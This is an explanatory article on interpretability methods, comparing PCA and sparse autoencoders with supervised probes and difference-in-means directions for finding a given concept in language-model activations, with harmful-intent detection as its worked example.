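# What sparse autoencoders and other unsupervised methods can and cannot say about given concepts

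## Concepts, directions and two kinds of question about them

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Much of it concerns large language models, the networks behind chat assistants, and much of that work looks for concepts. A concept is a property that a person can state in words and that a piece of text either has or lacks, such as "written in French", "mentions a dog" or "asks for help with a crime". *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022), a review of such work on image-recognition networks, describes the aim as finding out whether, how well, how and with which properties a network's internal numbers represent a concept.

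Two families of methods serve this aim. Supervised methods start from a named concept and examples that people have labelled. Unsupervised methods look for structure in the internal numbers alone. The best known are principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the numbers vary most, and the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the numbers from a few active units out of a large set. A person or another model then inspects and names the results. Researchers disagree about how much an unsupervised method can help someone who already has a concept in mind.

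### Activations and directions

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The list for one token at one layer is an activation. It often runs to thousands of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its results to the running list and does not overwrite it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this as

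new activation = old activation + attention output + MLP output,

where attention brings in information from other tokens and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each token's list on its own. The running sum has the name "residual stream", and most of the methods discussed here work on it.

A list of d numbers is also a point in a d-dimensional space, and a direction is an arrow of length one in that space. Projecting an activation h onto a direction w means multiplying their matching entries and adding the products, which gives a score s = w·h. For example, the activation (2, 1, 0) and the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) give a score of 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. With the same direction, the activation (−1, 0.5, 3) gives −0.2. Its large third entry has no effect because the direction's third entry is zero. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares a model processing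 an input to a person adjusting sliders, one for each of thousands of directions.

The idea that such a direction might represent a concept goes back to word vectors. In some early language models, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if the same direction separated male from female in both pairs. The pattern was less consistent than its fame suggests. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that one popular set of word vectors solved 75% of such analogies on the original kind of test but fewer than 30% on a larger one.

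A direction can carry meaning in a deep, nonlinear network partly because of how the parts of a transformer connect. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) points out that the last step, which turns an activation into a score for every possible next token, is a weighted sum, and so is one stage of attention. A weighted sum with weights w depends only on how far the activation lies along w. If a concept reaches the output through such a sum, the information about it must therefore lie along the same direction in every context. To check that the architecture was responsible, Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer on modular division and replaced the final weighted sum with a nonlinear step. The network reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear classifier on the same activations reached only about 20%. In some runs a regular circular structure emerged anyway,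 and in those the linear classifier succeeded. The argument applies only to concepts that the network passes on linearly, and it doesn't identify which concepts those are.

The general claim is called the linear representation hypothesis. Its strong version, that every concept a network uses corresponds to a direction, is false. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples, including the days of the week, which two language models arrange in a circle, and the numbers in two-digit addition, which lie on a spiral. The weak version, that some concepts correspond to directions, is well supported but nearly impossible to refute, because any concept that doesn't fit can be counted as an exception. To address this, they propose stating the model, layer, concept and data for every such claim.

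Someone looking for a chosen concept in a network may phrase it the wrong way, and the phrasing can greatly affect how well a classifier detects it. Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied a small model that had learned the board game Othello from records of moves. Linear classifiers trained on its activations to tell black discs from white ones reached only 62–75% accuracy. Classifiers trained to tell "my disc" from "your disc" on the same board reached 99%.

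### Why single neurons rarely match single concepts

Most concepts do not have their own neuron, that is, their own place in the list of numbers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of one neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network uses overlapping directions to represent more properties than its activations have dimensions. The overlap causes interference, because each property also affects the scores along directions that overlap with its own. The arrangement still works when properties are rare, because properties with overlapping directions are then seldom present together.

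*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to work out by hand. Two unrelated properties are each present (1) or absent (0), and both are stored in a single number, h = first − second. Then h is 1 when only the first is present, −1 when only the second is present, and 0 when both or neither are. If each property appears once in a hundred inputs, a decoder that always reads 0 as "both absent" is wrong only once in ten thousand inputs, when both are present. Two properties therefore fit into one dimension almost without loss, provided that the decoder can treat positive and negative values separately. A purely linear readout can account for at most half of the variance of either property, however rare they are.

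Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues also describe two properties stored at right angles in two dimensions. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both properties, but no information is lost and the properties still do not interfere. Barez and colleagues accordingly treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Whether or not superposition occurs, researchers have to search the whole space of directions, which is enormous.

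### Discovered concepts and given concepts

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes features from concepts, which much of the literature does not do clearly. A feature is a number that a network or a method computes for an input. A concept is a quality that the input may or may not have, and that somebody can describe in words. A feature is interpretable when its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. Other writers use the terms differently. Barez and colleagues, for instance, reserve "feature" for a structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and affects the behaviour connected with it, and they allow for concepts that no human phrase describes. The distinction is worth keeping because a computed feature may not match any concept, so a claim that it does needs evidence.

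Suppose a company has a large file of prompts that users have sent to its chat model, and an analyst asks what the model represents in them. The answer is a list of concepts that come out of the analysis, so nobody had to think of them beforehand. We call these discovered concepts. Peng and colleagues reproduce some that other researchers found this way in general text, including "Two-digit numbers in the 10-20 range", "Something that ends in 'it'" and "Dangers of Bleach and Ammonia".

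Or the analyst might ask, "Does this model represent harmful intent here, and how strongly?" Here the concept is an input, fixed before anyone looked at an activation, and the answer has to be about that concept and not a closely related one. The bleach entry is closely related to harmful intent but distinct from it. A parent who asks which cleaning products to keep apart has no harmful intent, and many harmful requests involve no chemistry.

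The same division appears in work on images. In *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) write that supervised methods check whether a network encodes a specified concept, while unsupervised methods try to identify what the network has learned. They add that the structures unsupervised methods find still need manual labelling before they count as concepts.

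Harmful intent is a good running example because people have a practical reason to detect it. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful by using them to detect harmful intent in user prompts. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) treated it as a given concept, taking 100 harmful instructions from one public collection and 100 ordinary ones from another and finding the direction that best separated their activations. The experiment covered 12 small models, and the test prompts included three collections that were not used to find the direction, one of which contained innocent requests that look harmful.

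How well labelled examples define a concept depends on how well they were chosen. In that experiment, all the harmful instructions originally ended in a full stop and most of the ordinary ones did not, so a classifier using only punctuation could have separated them almost perfectly. Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation before starting, because otherwise the "harmful intent" direction might have represented the presence of a full stop.

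### What analysing a given concept can mean

"Analyse" covers at least six jobs, and success at one does not guarantee success at another.

- Detecting the concept means deciding, prompt by prompt, whether it is present. A score and a threshold are enough.
- Measuring its strength asks more of the score. A prompt with twice the score should have more of the property in some sense that can be checked, and not merely be longer or ruder.
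- Finding where the network represents it means naming the layer and the token positions, and perhaps the direction. There may be no single answer. In four models Llorente-Saguer compared two ways of reading the same layer, one pooling all the tokens of a prompt and the other using only the last token. The resulting directions lay about 73 degrees apart, and both detected harmful intent well.
- Steering means changing the output by changing the activation, most simply by adding a multiple of the direction: h becomes h + αw, where α sets the dose.
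- Removing the concept means taking the information out, for example by subtracting the part of the activation that lies along w, so that h becomes h − (w·h)w. The test is whether a fresh classifier can still find the concept in what remains. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, call whatever it finds "leakage".
- Declaring the concept absent means concluding that the network does not represent it in these inputs, or at all.

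A concept that can be detected in a network can't necessarily be used to steer it, because a network can hold information that it never uses. Lee, Canby and colleagues distinguish whether a representation has formed, which a classifier on activations can establish, from whether the network uses it, which takes an intervention and a measured change in the output. In the models Llorente-Saguer studied, representing a request as harmful is evidently separate from refusing it. Some of the 12 models were versions from which other developers had removed the tendency to refuse harmful requests, and harmful intent was as easy to detect in those as in the originals, to within 0.003 on the measure explained below.

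Absence is the hardest of the six to establish. Barez and colleagues note that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent, which is one of their reasons for looking inside networks. But finding nothing inside a network is also weak evidence of absence. In the example of two properties stored in one number, a linear readout scores badly on information that another decoder recovers almost perfectly. Lee, Canby and colleagues mention a real case in which a linear map captures the relation between countries and their capitals in the activations of some language models but fails for companies and their chief executives, although the models had learned both sets of facts well.

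### Scoring detection: AUROC

Most experiments that compare methods report detection, and most of these use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.

Say three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. That makes nine pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt. The harmful prompt has the higher score in all of them except one, where 0.4 meets 0.6. The AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Only the order counts, so doubling every score changes nothing, and nobody has to choose a threshold. In symbols, with n₊ positive and n₋ negative examples,

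AUROC = (number of pairs in which the positive scores higher) / (n₊ × n₋),

with ties counting one half. Llorente-Saguer used a smoothed version of this count as the quantity to maximise when searching for the direction, replacing each pair's all-or-nothing comparison with a value that rises gradually from 0 to 1.

The direction found in that way reached an average AUROC of 0.982 over the 12 models. A simpler method, subtracting the average harmless activation from the average harmful one, reached 0.975. This small difference matters for a filter. At a threshold where 1% of harmless prompts trigger a false alarm, the optimised direction catches about 80% of the harmful prompts and the simpler one about 71%. A deployed safety classifier with nine billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.94 on the same prompts and caught 30% at the same false-alarm rate. Even that rate means a thousand false alarms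 per hundred thousand harmless prompts, so a filter on a busy service may need a stricter threshold still. AUROC is a fair way to compare rankings, but it averages over all thresholds, including many that no one would use, so it is a poor guide to whether a detector is good enough.

### The claim to be tested

Naowarat and colleagues compare five supervised ways of turning labelled examples into one or more directions. They leave out unsupervised methods such as PCA and sparse autoencoders because, they write, these may find interpretable concepts after the fact but "cannot be used to analyze given concepts of interest". Their experiments don't test this claim. Peng and colleagues take the milder position that sparse autoencoders may be less effective for acting on known concepts but are powerful for finding unknown ones.

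"Cannot" can mean two things here. The narrower meaning is that the methods don't take a concept as input. They take activations and return directions, whatever concept the analyst hoped to study. The wider meaning is that the directions remain useless for a given concept even after someone searches them using labelled examples and picks the closest match. This wider claim is a prediction about experiments, and it could hold for steering but fail for detection, or the reverse. Schwalbe had already described the procedure it rules out, which is to mine concepts from the network without labels and then compare the results with the given concept.

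## How PCA, sparse autoencoders and other unsupervised methods choose directions

An unsupervised method chooses directions to maximize or minimize an objective computed from the activations alone. PCA maximizes the variance along its directions. A sparse autoencoder minimizes the error in reconstructing each activation from a few directions, often with an added penalty. A given concept gets its own direction only if that happens to improve the objective.

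### Principal component analysis

PCA starts by centring the data, which means subtracting the average activation from every activation. The next step is the covariance matrix, a square table with one row and one column for each entry of the activation. For n centred activations h₁, …, hₙ the matrix is

C = (1/n)(h₁h₁ᵀ + … + hₙhₙᵀ).

The diagonal of the covariance matrix C holds the variance of each entry, and the other cells show how much two entries rise and fall together. The variance of the scores along a direction v is vᵀCv. The first principal component is the direction that makes this largest, which is the leading eigenvector of C. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, so Cv = λv, and λ is the variance along v. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones.

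Suppose that activations have only two entries. The first varies with a standard deviation of 5 for reasons unrelated to the concept, such as prompt length. The second is +1 in the half of prompts where the concept is present and −1 in the rest, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The variance is 5² = 25 along axis 1 and 1² + 0.5² = 1.25 along axis 2, so axis 1 is the first principal component, with 25/26.25 ≈ 95% of the variance. Its AUROC for the concept is 0.5, no better than guessing. Along axis 2, a random positive example scores 2 points higher than a random negative one on average, and the standard deviation of that difference is √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71. If the noise is normally distributed, the positive example scores higher 99.8% of the time, so the AUROC is about 0.998.

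In this example, PCA preserves the concept as the second component, axis 2, and anyone with labelled prompts could find it by testing both components. But the usual way to simplify data with PCA is to keep only the components with the most variance, which would discard the concept here. The ranking also depends on units. Dividing every value on axis 1 by ten lowers its variance to 0.25 and makes the concept the first component, although the prompts are no easier to classify.

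Variance can be more unevenly distributed in real models than in the example. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured ten language models and found that the first component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in a middle layer. The cause is a small number of enormous values, called massive activations, which early layers write into a few entries at a few tokens. These values draw other tokens' attention to those tokens and depend little on what the text says. In Llama-3.1-8B they sit mainly at the first token, and leaving that token out cuts the first component's share from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share is still 99.7% without the first token. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) also reports large differences between models. In a smaller Qwen model with values of around 8,000, one or two components cover 50–90% of the variance in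 the middle layers, while covering that much takes hundreds of components in models without such outliers.

A concept can therefore be easy to read from activations and still not show up in the leading components. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, trained a small Llama model on six sets of facts, one after another, each about different people identified by random names. They then tested whether they could tell from the activations which set a name came from. The groups largely overlap in plots of the activations, including plots on the first two principal components. Yet a linear probe, a classifier trained on labelled activations, distinguished names in the first set from names in the last with over 90% accuracy, even though the test names were held out from its training. Accuracy fell to 50% when the labels were shuffled.

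### Factorisation under different constraints

PCA belongs to a wider family. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that the main ways of extracting concepts from image classifiers at the time all solved one problem. Stack the activations as the rows of a matrix A and look for two smaller matrices such that

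A ≈ UVᵀ,

with the squared error as small as possible. The columns of V are the directions, which together make up the dictionary. Each row of U lists how much of each direction goes into one activation. The methods differ in what they allow U and V to contain. The table gives the constraints, along with the results that Fel and colleagues obtained near the output of an image classifier called ResNet50, averaged over ten classes of image.

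| Method | Constraint | Relative error | Share of weights that are zero | Change in directions between subsets of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Directions at right angles | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| k-means | One direction per activation, with weight 1 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation | No negative numbers in U or V | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

For any fixed number of directions, a theorem guarantees that PCA has the lowest reconstruction error. But every direction contributes to every activation, and PCA's directions shift the most when the data change. k-means sorts activations into clusters and replaces each one with the centre of its cluster. This is stable, but a prompt that is both in French and about a crime has to go into a single cluster. Non-negative matrix factorisation can only add directions, so none can cancel another. This tends to yield recognisable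 parts, such as a rabbit's ears. It needs activations without negative entries, so it doesn't apply directly to a language model's residual stream.

The constraints also affect which concepts can appear. Fel and colleagues point out that if every picture in a collection of dog pictures shows the dog's head, the head adds nothing to the variance, and PCA may miss it. Similarly, a file containing only harmful requests lacks the variation PCA would need to find harmful intent.

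Researchers working on image generators had already compared PCA with supervised methods. A generative adversarial network turns a random vector into a picture, and moving the vector along a direction changes the picture. Supervised methods started from an attribute such as age and used labelled pictures or a classifier to find its direction. In *GANSpace*, Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) instead ran PCA and gave users a slider for each component, so that they could see its effect and name it. They contrasted this browsing with the request "show me your representation for smile". Some of their edits looked very close to the supervised ones, but others changed more than intended, and one leading component changed both head rotation and apparent gender. They also picked out the matching components by hand, knowing which attributes they were looking for. In *Exploring Semantic Variations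 in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023) got cleaner edits by replacing PCA with independent component analysis, which seeks statistically independent directions. In *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023) applied PCA and a supervised method to diffusion models, a newer kind of generator. PCA produced directions for pose, age, gender and smiling, but none for small local changes such as closing the eyes. The supervised method gave a direction for any attribute that their classifier could label, including glasses.

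### The sparse autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network that turns its input into a list of internal values and rebuilds the input from them. As Peng and colleagues explain, an autoencoder with fewer internal units than input entries and no nonlinear step does much the same thing as PCA. A sparse autoencoder has more units than the activation has entries but lets only a few be active at a time, because a large body of text covers many concepts and any one passage covers only a handful. This design also suits superposition, since the sparse autoencoder can learn more directions than the activation has entries, and those directions can overlap. PCA can return at most one direction per entry, all at right angles to each other.

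Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the basic version as follows, with h for the activation:

z = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_pre) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_pre

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The encoder (first line) subtracts an offset from the activation and projects the result onto each latent's reading direction, a row of W_enc. It then adds a separate offset for each latent, and ReLU sets negative results to zero. The decoder (second line) multiplies each latent's value by that latent's writing direction, a column of W_dec, and adds everything up to form the reconstruction ĥ. The loss is the squared error of the reconstruction plus an L1 penalty, which is λ times the sum of the latent values. Training adjusts all the matrices and offsets to lower the average loss over many tokens. No term in the loss refers to a concept. The design has changed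 little since, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses almost the same encoder and decoder.

A latent needs two directions because the best direction for reading a property from an activation may differ from the direction in which the network wrote it. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, use a simple model in which an activation is a concept's strength α times a writing direction, plus an unrelated amount β times a distracting direction. If the writing direction is (1, 0) and the distracting direction is (1, 1), the activation is (α + β, β). Its dot product with the writing direction is α + β, but its dot product with the reading direction (1, −1) is exactly α, because the reading direction is at right angles to the distracting one. Doumanoglou and colleagues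 find reading directions in image classifiers by clustering activations rather than reconstructing them, so unsupervised methods can learn a dictionary without reconstruction.

Training can turn a latent towards a pattern that recurs in the activations. Suppose activations such as (3, 1) are common, and the dictionary has one latent along (1, 0) and another along (0, 1), only one of which may be active at a time. The best available reconstruction of (3, 1) is then (3, 0), with a squared error of 1. Turning the first latent to (0.95, 0.32), the direction of (3, 1), reduces the error to almost zero. If the two entries of the activation stood for separate concepts that often appear together, the latent would now represent their combination.

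Sparse autoencoders differ mainly in how they keep most latents at zero. An L1 penalty does this but also shrinks the latents that stay active. If a single latent has to rebuild a feature of size a, the loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the latent's value is 0.8 for a feature of size 1, and zero for any feature smaller than 0.2. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the penalty with TopK, which keeps the k largest latent values for each token and sets the rest to zero. This fixes the sparsity in advance, and it gave better reconstructions at the same number of active latents. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes the main alternatives. BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of tokens, so a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one. JumpReLU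 learns a threshold for each latent. Gated autoencoders compute separately whether a latent is active and how strongly.

Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens of activations from GPT-4. Many latents in a dictionary that large can stop activating during training. Up to 90% did so in some of the team's tests without countermeasures, but only 7% did in the largest dictionary, which was trained with countermeasures. The reconstruction was still far from complete. When the team replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructed ones, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. Even a perfect reconstruction would not prove that the latents were meaningful. An unlimited dictionary with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything by storing a separate direction for every possible activation,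 without revealing any structure.

### Why the budget matters

Even 16 million latents may be too few to give every property its own, in which case training has to leave some out. If features lie at right angles, their squared errors add up. Leaving out a feature that has size a and is present on a fraction p of tokens therefore adds a² to the squared error on those tokens and nothing on the others, which averages to p × a² per token.

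Omitting a feature of size 1 that is present on one token in a hundred adds 0.01 × 1² = 0.01 to the average squared reconstruction error. Omitting a feature three times as large but present on one token in a hundred thousand adds 0.00001 × 3² = 0.00009. The common feature therefore adds about 110 times as much error, and the rare one would have to be about 32 times the common one's size to add the same amount. The calculation doesn't include how much either feature matters to the person running the analysis. If harmful requests are rare in the training text, a latent for harmful intent competes with latents for commas, common words and web page layout.

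Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, develop this reasoning into a general model. If pᵢ is the frequency of feature i, nᵢ the number of latents devoted to it and Lᵢ(nᵢ) the loss that remains whenever it appears, the expected loss is

p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …,

and the nᵢ have to add up to the size of the dictionary, N. When every feature is a single direction of the same size, the best solution gives one latent to each of the N most frequent features. Michaud and colleagues note that this matches what Templeton and colleagues had observed in dictionaries trained on a Claude model, which acquired concepts roughly in order of their frequency. They also acknowledge that overlapping directions break the model's assumptions, so the calculation gives a tendency and not an exact rule.

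Features that need more than one direction draw on the same limited number of latents. Some models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle. An autoencoder can cover a circle with two directions, or it can lower its loss a little further by placing many latents around it, each active on a short arc. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, the most common feature could absorb latents in this way without limit, and a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features. They leave open whether this happens in real dictionaries. When points on their artificial shapes also varied in their distance from the centre, which may be more realistic, extra latents soon stopped lowering the loss and the problem went away.

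An analyst can change which concepts the budget favours, because p describes the training text and not the model. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite work in which specialised sampling improved access to rare concepts. But an analyst who gathers extra harmful requests to get a latent for them has already put the given concept into the analysis.

Judging a dictionary by its average squared error introduces the same bias. Delisle and Tan trained dictionaries on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance in its activations. Nearly all of that variance lay along the first component, which the massive activations dominate and the dictionaries rebuilt almost perfectly. The dictionaries missed 33% of the variance along all other directions, where most distinctions between texts have to lie. Removing the first component before training and adding it back afterwards cut this error by about a third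 in Qwen, but by less than 5% in the other models Delisle and Tan tried.

### What each encoder assumes about concepts

A concept that occurs often enough may still lack a latent if its region of activation space has the wrong shape. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each sparse autoencoder design restricts the kind of region in which a latent can be active. A latent can match a concept well only if the concept occupies a region of that kind.

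With ReLU or JumpReLU, a latent is active when the projection onto its reading direction exceeds a threshold, so its active region lies on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose two concepts lie along the same direction, the first with projections between 1 and 2 and the second with projections between 3 and 4. Any threshold low enough to capture the first also captures the second, so no threshold on that direction isolates the first.

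In TopK, a latent is active only if its value is among the k largest. Without offsets, doubling an activation doubles every latent's value and leaves the ranking unchanged, so the region where a latent is active is a wedge that depends on angle and not on distance from the origin. TopK also uses the same number of latents for every token, so it suits concepts that all need the same number of dimensions.

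Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial clusters. They scored latents with F1, which reaches 1 only when a latent is active on all examples of a concept and on nothing else. ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached 1 for a cluster that a flat boundary could separate from the others, but never exceeded 0.5 for a cluster that no flat boundary could separate. In another test, five clusters occupied between 6 and 126 dimensions, and TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions.

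They then designed an encoder called SpaDE that compares distances in place of projections. Each latent has a prototype, a point wᵢ in activation space, and the encoder computes

z = Sparsemax(−λ‖h − wᵢ‖²), taken over all latents i.

Sparsemax subtracts one common number from all the values and sets any negative results to zero, choosing the number so that the remaining values add up to 1. With λ = 1 and squared distances of 0.1, 0.3 and 2 to three prototypes, the latents are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. If the second squared distance grows to 1.5, they become 1, 0 and 0. The number of active latents therefore varies with the input, and each latent responds to inputs near its prototype.

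SpaDE's best latents reached an F1 of 1 on both kinds of artificial cluster, on parts of speech in a two-layer language model trained on an artificial grammar, and on some of ten classes of photograph. The experiments covered only mutually exclusive concepts, such as noun and verb or fish and church. A prompt to a chat model can be in French, polite and harmful at once, so the ranking of designs may not carry over to harmful intent. SpaDE also makes its own assumption, that concepts are separated by distance. Choosing an encoder in effect means guessing a concept's geometry before knowing how the network stores it.

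### Naming the latents

Training produces latents that are numbered but not named. Analysts label them afterwards, usually with a language model because there are thousands or millions of them. In the basic procedure that Peng and colleagues describe, the analyst runs a collection of texts through the autoencoder, picks some texts where a latent has a high value and some where it has a low value, and asks the language model what the high-valued texts have in common. The answer, perhaps "questions about cleaning products", becomes the label.

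Doumanoglou and colleagues take the names from an existing list instead. They use Network Dissection, which compares the regions where a direction responds in a set of pictures with regions that people have labeled, such as sky, wheel or fur, and assigns the label that fits best. The method can't choose a concept that nobody labeled, even if the direction represents it well.

To score a label, a second language model reads new texts and marks those that fit it, and the analyst compares the marks with the latent's values. Alternatively, a model writes texts that fit the label, and the analyst checks whether the latent responds. Recall is the share of the latent's activations that the label predicts, and precision is the share of the label's predictions on which the latent is active. Gao and colleagues warn that scores which depend mostly on recall favour labels that are too broad. In their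 example, a unit responded at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a label that covered every "stop" still scored highly.

Measuring precision with a large language model took a lot of compute, so Gao and colleagues used a less demanding method that describes a latent by patterns of tokens. It takes passages on which the latent is active, trims each to the shortest ending that still activates it, and replaces words with blanks to see which ones matter. The method builds the description from up to 16 activations and tests its recall on another 16. The results varied widely, with one latent's description reaching a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, and another's only 0.06 and 0.05. A low score can mean that the latent has no clear meaning, or only that token patterns are too crude to express that meaning.

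The choice of test texts matters as much as the formula. Peng and colleagues note that a generic label may be enough to tell a latent's strongest examples from random text, while a very specific label may miss examples that activate the latent moderately. They add that researchers have not agreed on how to sample. Lamsiyah and colleagues consider the support for a label weak if it rests only on selected activating examples, moderate if the label predicts the latent's behaviour on new positive and negative texts, and stronger if it still predicts correctly on hard negatives, which are texts that resemble the concept but lack it. For a latent labelled "harmful intent", a hard negative could be a parent's question about which cleaning products to keep apart. Lamsiyah and colleagues also cite a comparison in which autoencoders trained on randomised networks got average scores similar to those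 for trained networks in several settings, so a good average is weak evidence that the latents reflect what a network learned.

Labelling scores measure how well a phrase predicts a latent's activity, but someone with a given concept needs to know how well the latent detects that concept. Suppose a thousand passages contain "stop", and the unit described by Gao and colleagues is active on a hundred of them and nowhere else. The label "stop" then has perfect recall and 10% precision. The unit has perfect precision as a detector for "stop", but its recall is only 10% because it misses nine hundred passages. Since a label's precision is the latent's recall as a detector, a score that ignores precision doesn't show how many cases the latent misses, which is what matters most to someone who has to find them all.

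## How supervised estimators measure a given concept

A supervised estimator starts with a concept, whereas post hoc labelling finds features first and then names them. The analyst collects texts with and without the concept, runs the network on both sets, and records the activations at one layer. The analyst then computes a direction or a classifier that tells the two sets apart.

Whether a supervised estimator measures the intended concept depends on the examples. It receives two sets of activations, without the concept's name, and returns whatever direction separates them. An analyst looking for "harmful intent" who compares harmful requests with cookery questions may get a direction for crime as a topic. Comparing the same requests with news reports about crime should bring the direction closer to intent. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues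 (2017) studied image classifiers and defined each concept by a set of pictures, in some experiments only 30 from a search engine. They usually used random pictures as negative examples, but to separate closely related concepts, such as dotted and striped textures, they used pictures of the other concepts.

### Difference in means and the linear probe

The simplest estimator subtracts one average from another:

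w = (average activation with the concept) − (average activation without it).

If the positive examples are (3, 1) and (5, 1) and the negative ones are (1, 0) and (1, 2), the averages are (4, 1) and (1, 1), and their difference, w, is (3, 0). The second entry of w is zero because the second entries have the same average in both sets, even though they vary among the negatives. Computing w requires no training. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, scales w to length one, uses the projection w·h as the detection score, and adds a multiple of w to the activations to steer.

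A linear probe learns its direction by trial and error. The usual version is logistic regression, which turns the projection into a probability,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

and pays a loss of −log p on a positive example and −log(1 − p) on a negative one. If w·h + b is 2, then p is 0.88. The loss is 0.13 if the example really is positive and 2.13 if it is negative, so confident mistakes cost the most. Training adjusts w and the offset b in small steps to lower the average loss. When there are fewer examples than entries in an activation, a linear classifier can almost always separate the training set perfectly, whatever the labels say. Analysts therefore add a penalty on large weights and judge the probe on examples that it has not seen.

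Both estimators need one label per activation, but people usually label whole texts. Wu and colleagues give each token the label of its text, so every "the" in a passage about the Golden Gate Bridge counts as a positive example of the bridge. This adds noise to the training labels. The analyst still has to decide how to combine the token scores into one score for the passage.

### Why the two estimators disagree

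Suppose a concept raises the activation by 2 along axis 1 and has no effect on axis 2. Both axes have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the noise on the two axes has a correlation of 0.8. With enough examples, the difference in means points along (1, 0). Along this direction, a random positive example scores 2 points higher on average than a random negative one, and the standard deviation of that difference is √2 ≈ 1.41. The positive example scores higher 92% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.92.

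The best linear classifier points along (1, −0.8). Its score, h₁ − 0.8h₂, still differs by 2 on average between the classes, because the concept doesn't affect axis 2. But most of the noise on axis 1 also appears on axis 2, and subtracting 0.8 times axis 2 cancels it. The variance falls from 1 to 1 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36, the standard deviation falls to 0.6, and the AUROC rises to 0.99. In general, the best direction under these assumptions is Σ⁻¹δ, where δ is the difference in means and Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise. The two estimators give the same direction if the noise is uncorrelated and equally large on every axis.

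The classifier keeps its advantage only if the structure of the noise stays the same. The table shows how the same two directions perform on new data with a different correlation between the axes.

| Direction | AUROC at correlation 0.8 | at 0 | at −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, (1, 0) | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Best classifier for the training data, (1, −0.8) | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

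*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes this problem for brain recordings. In one example, the best classifier gives twice as much weight to a channel with no information about the experimental condition as to the channel that has that information. A surgeon who read such weights as a map of where a function is located in the brain might cut in the wrong place. Haufe and colleagues call the classifier's direction a filter and the direction along which the signal appears in the data a pattern. These are the reading and writing directions, which sparse autoencoders also keep separate.

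A filter can be turned into a pattern by measuring how each entry of the activation varies with the filter's score s = w·h:

pattern = Cov(h, s) / Var(s).

In the two-axis example with equal numbers of positive and negative cases, the covariance with the score is 1.36 on axis 1 and 0 on axis 2, so converting the filter (1, −0.8) recovers the pattern (1, 0). The conversion can't correct a bad probe, because if the score tracks punctuation instead of the concept, the pattern shows how the network represents punctuation.

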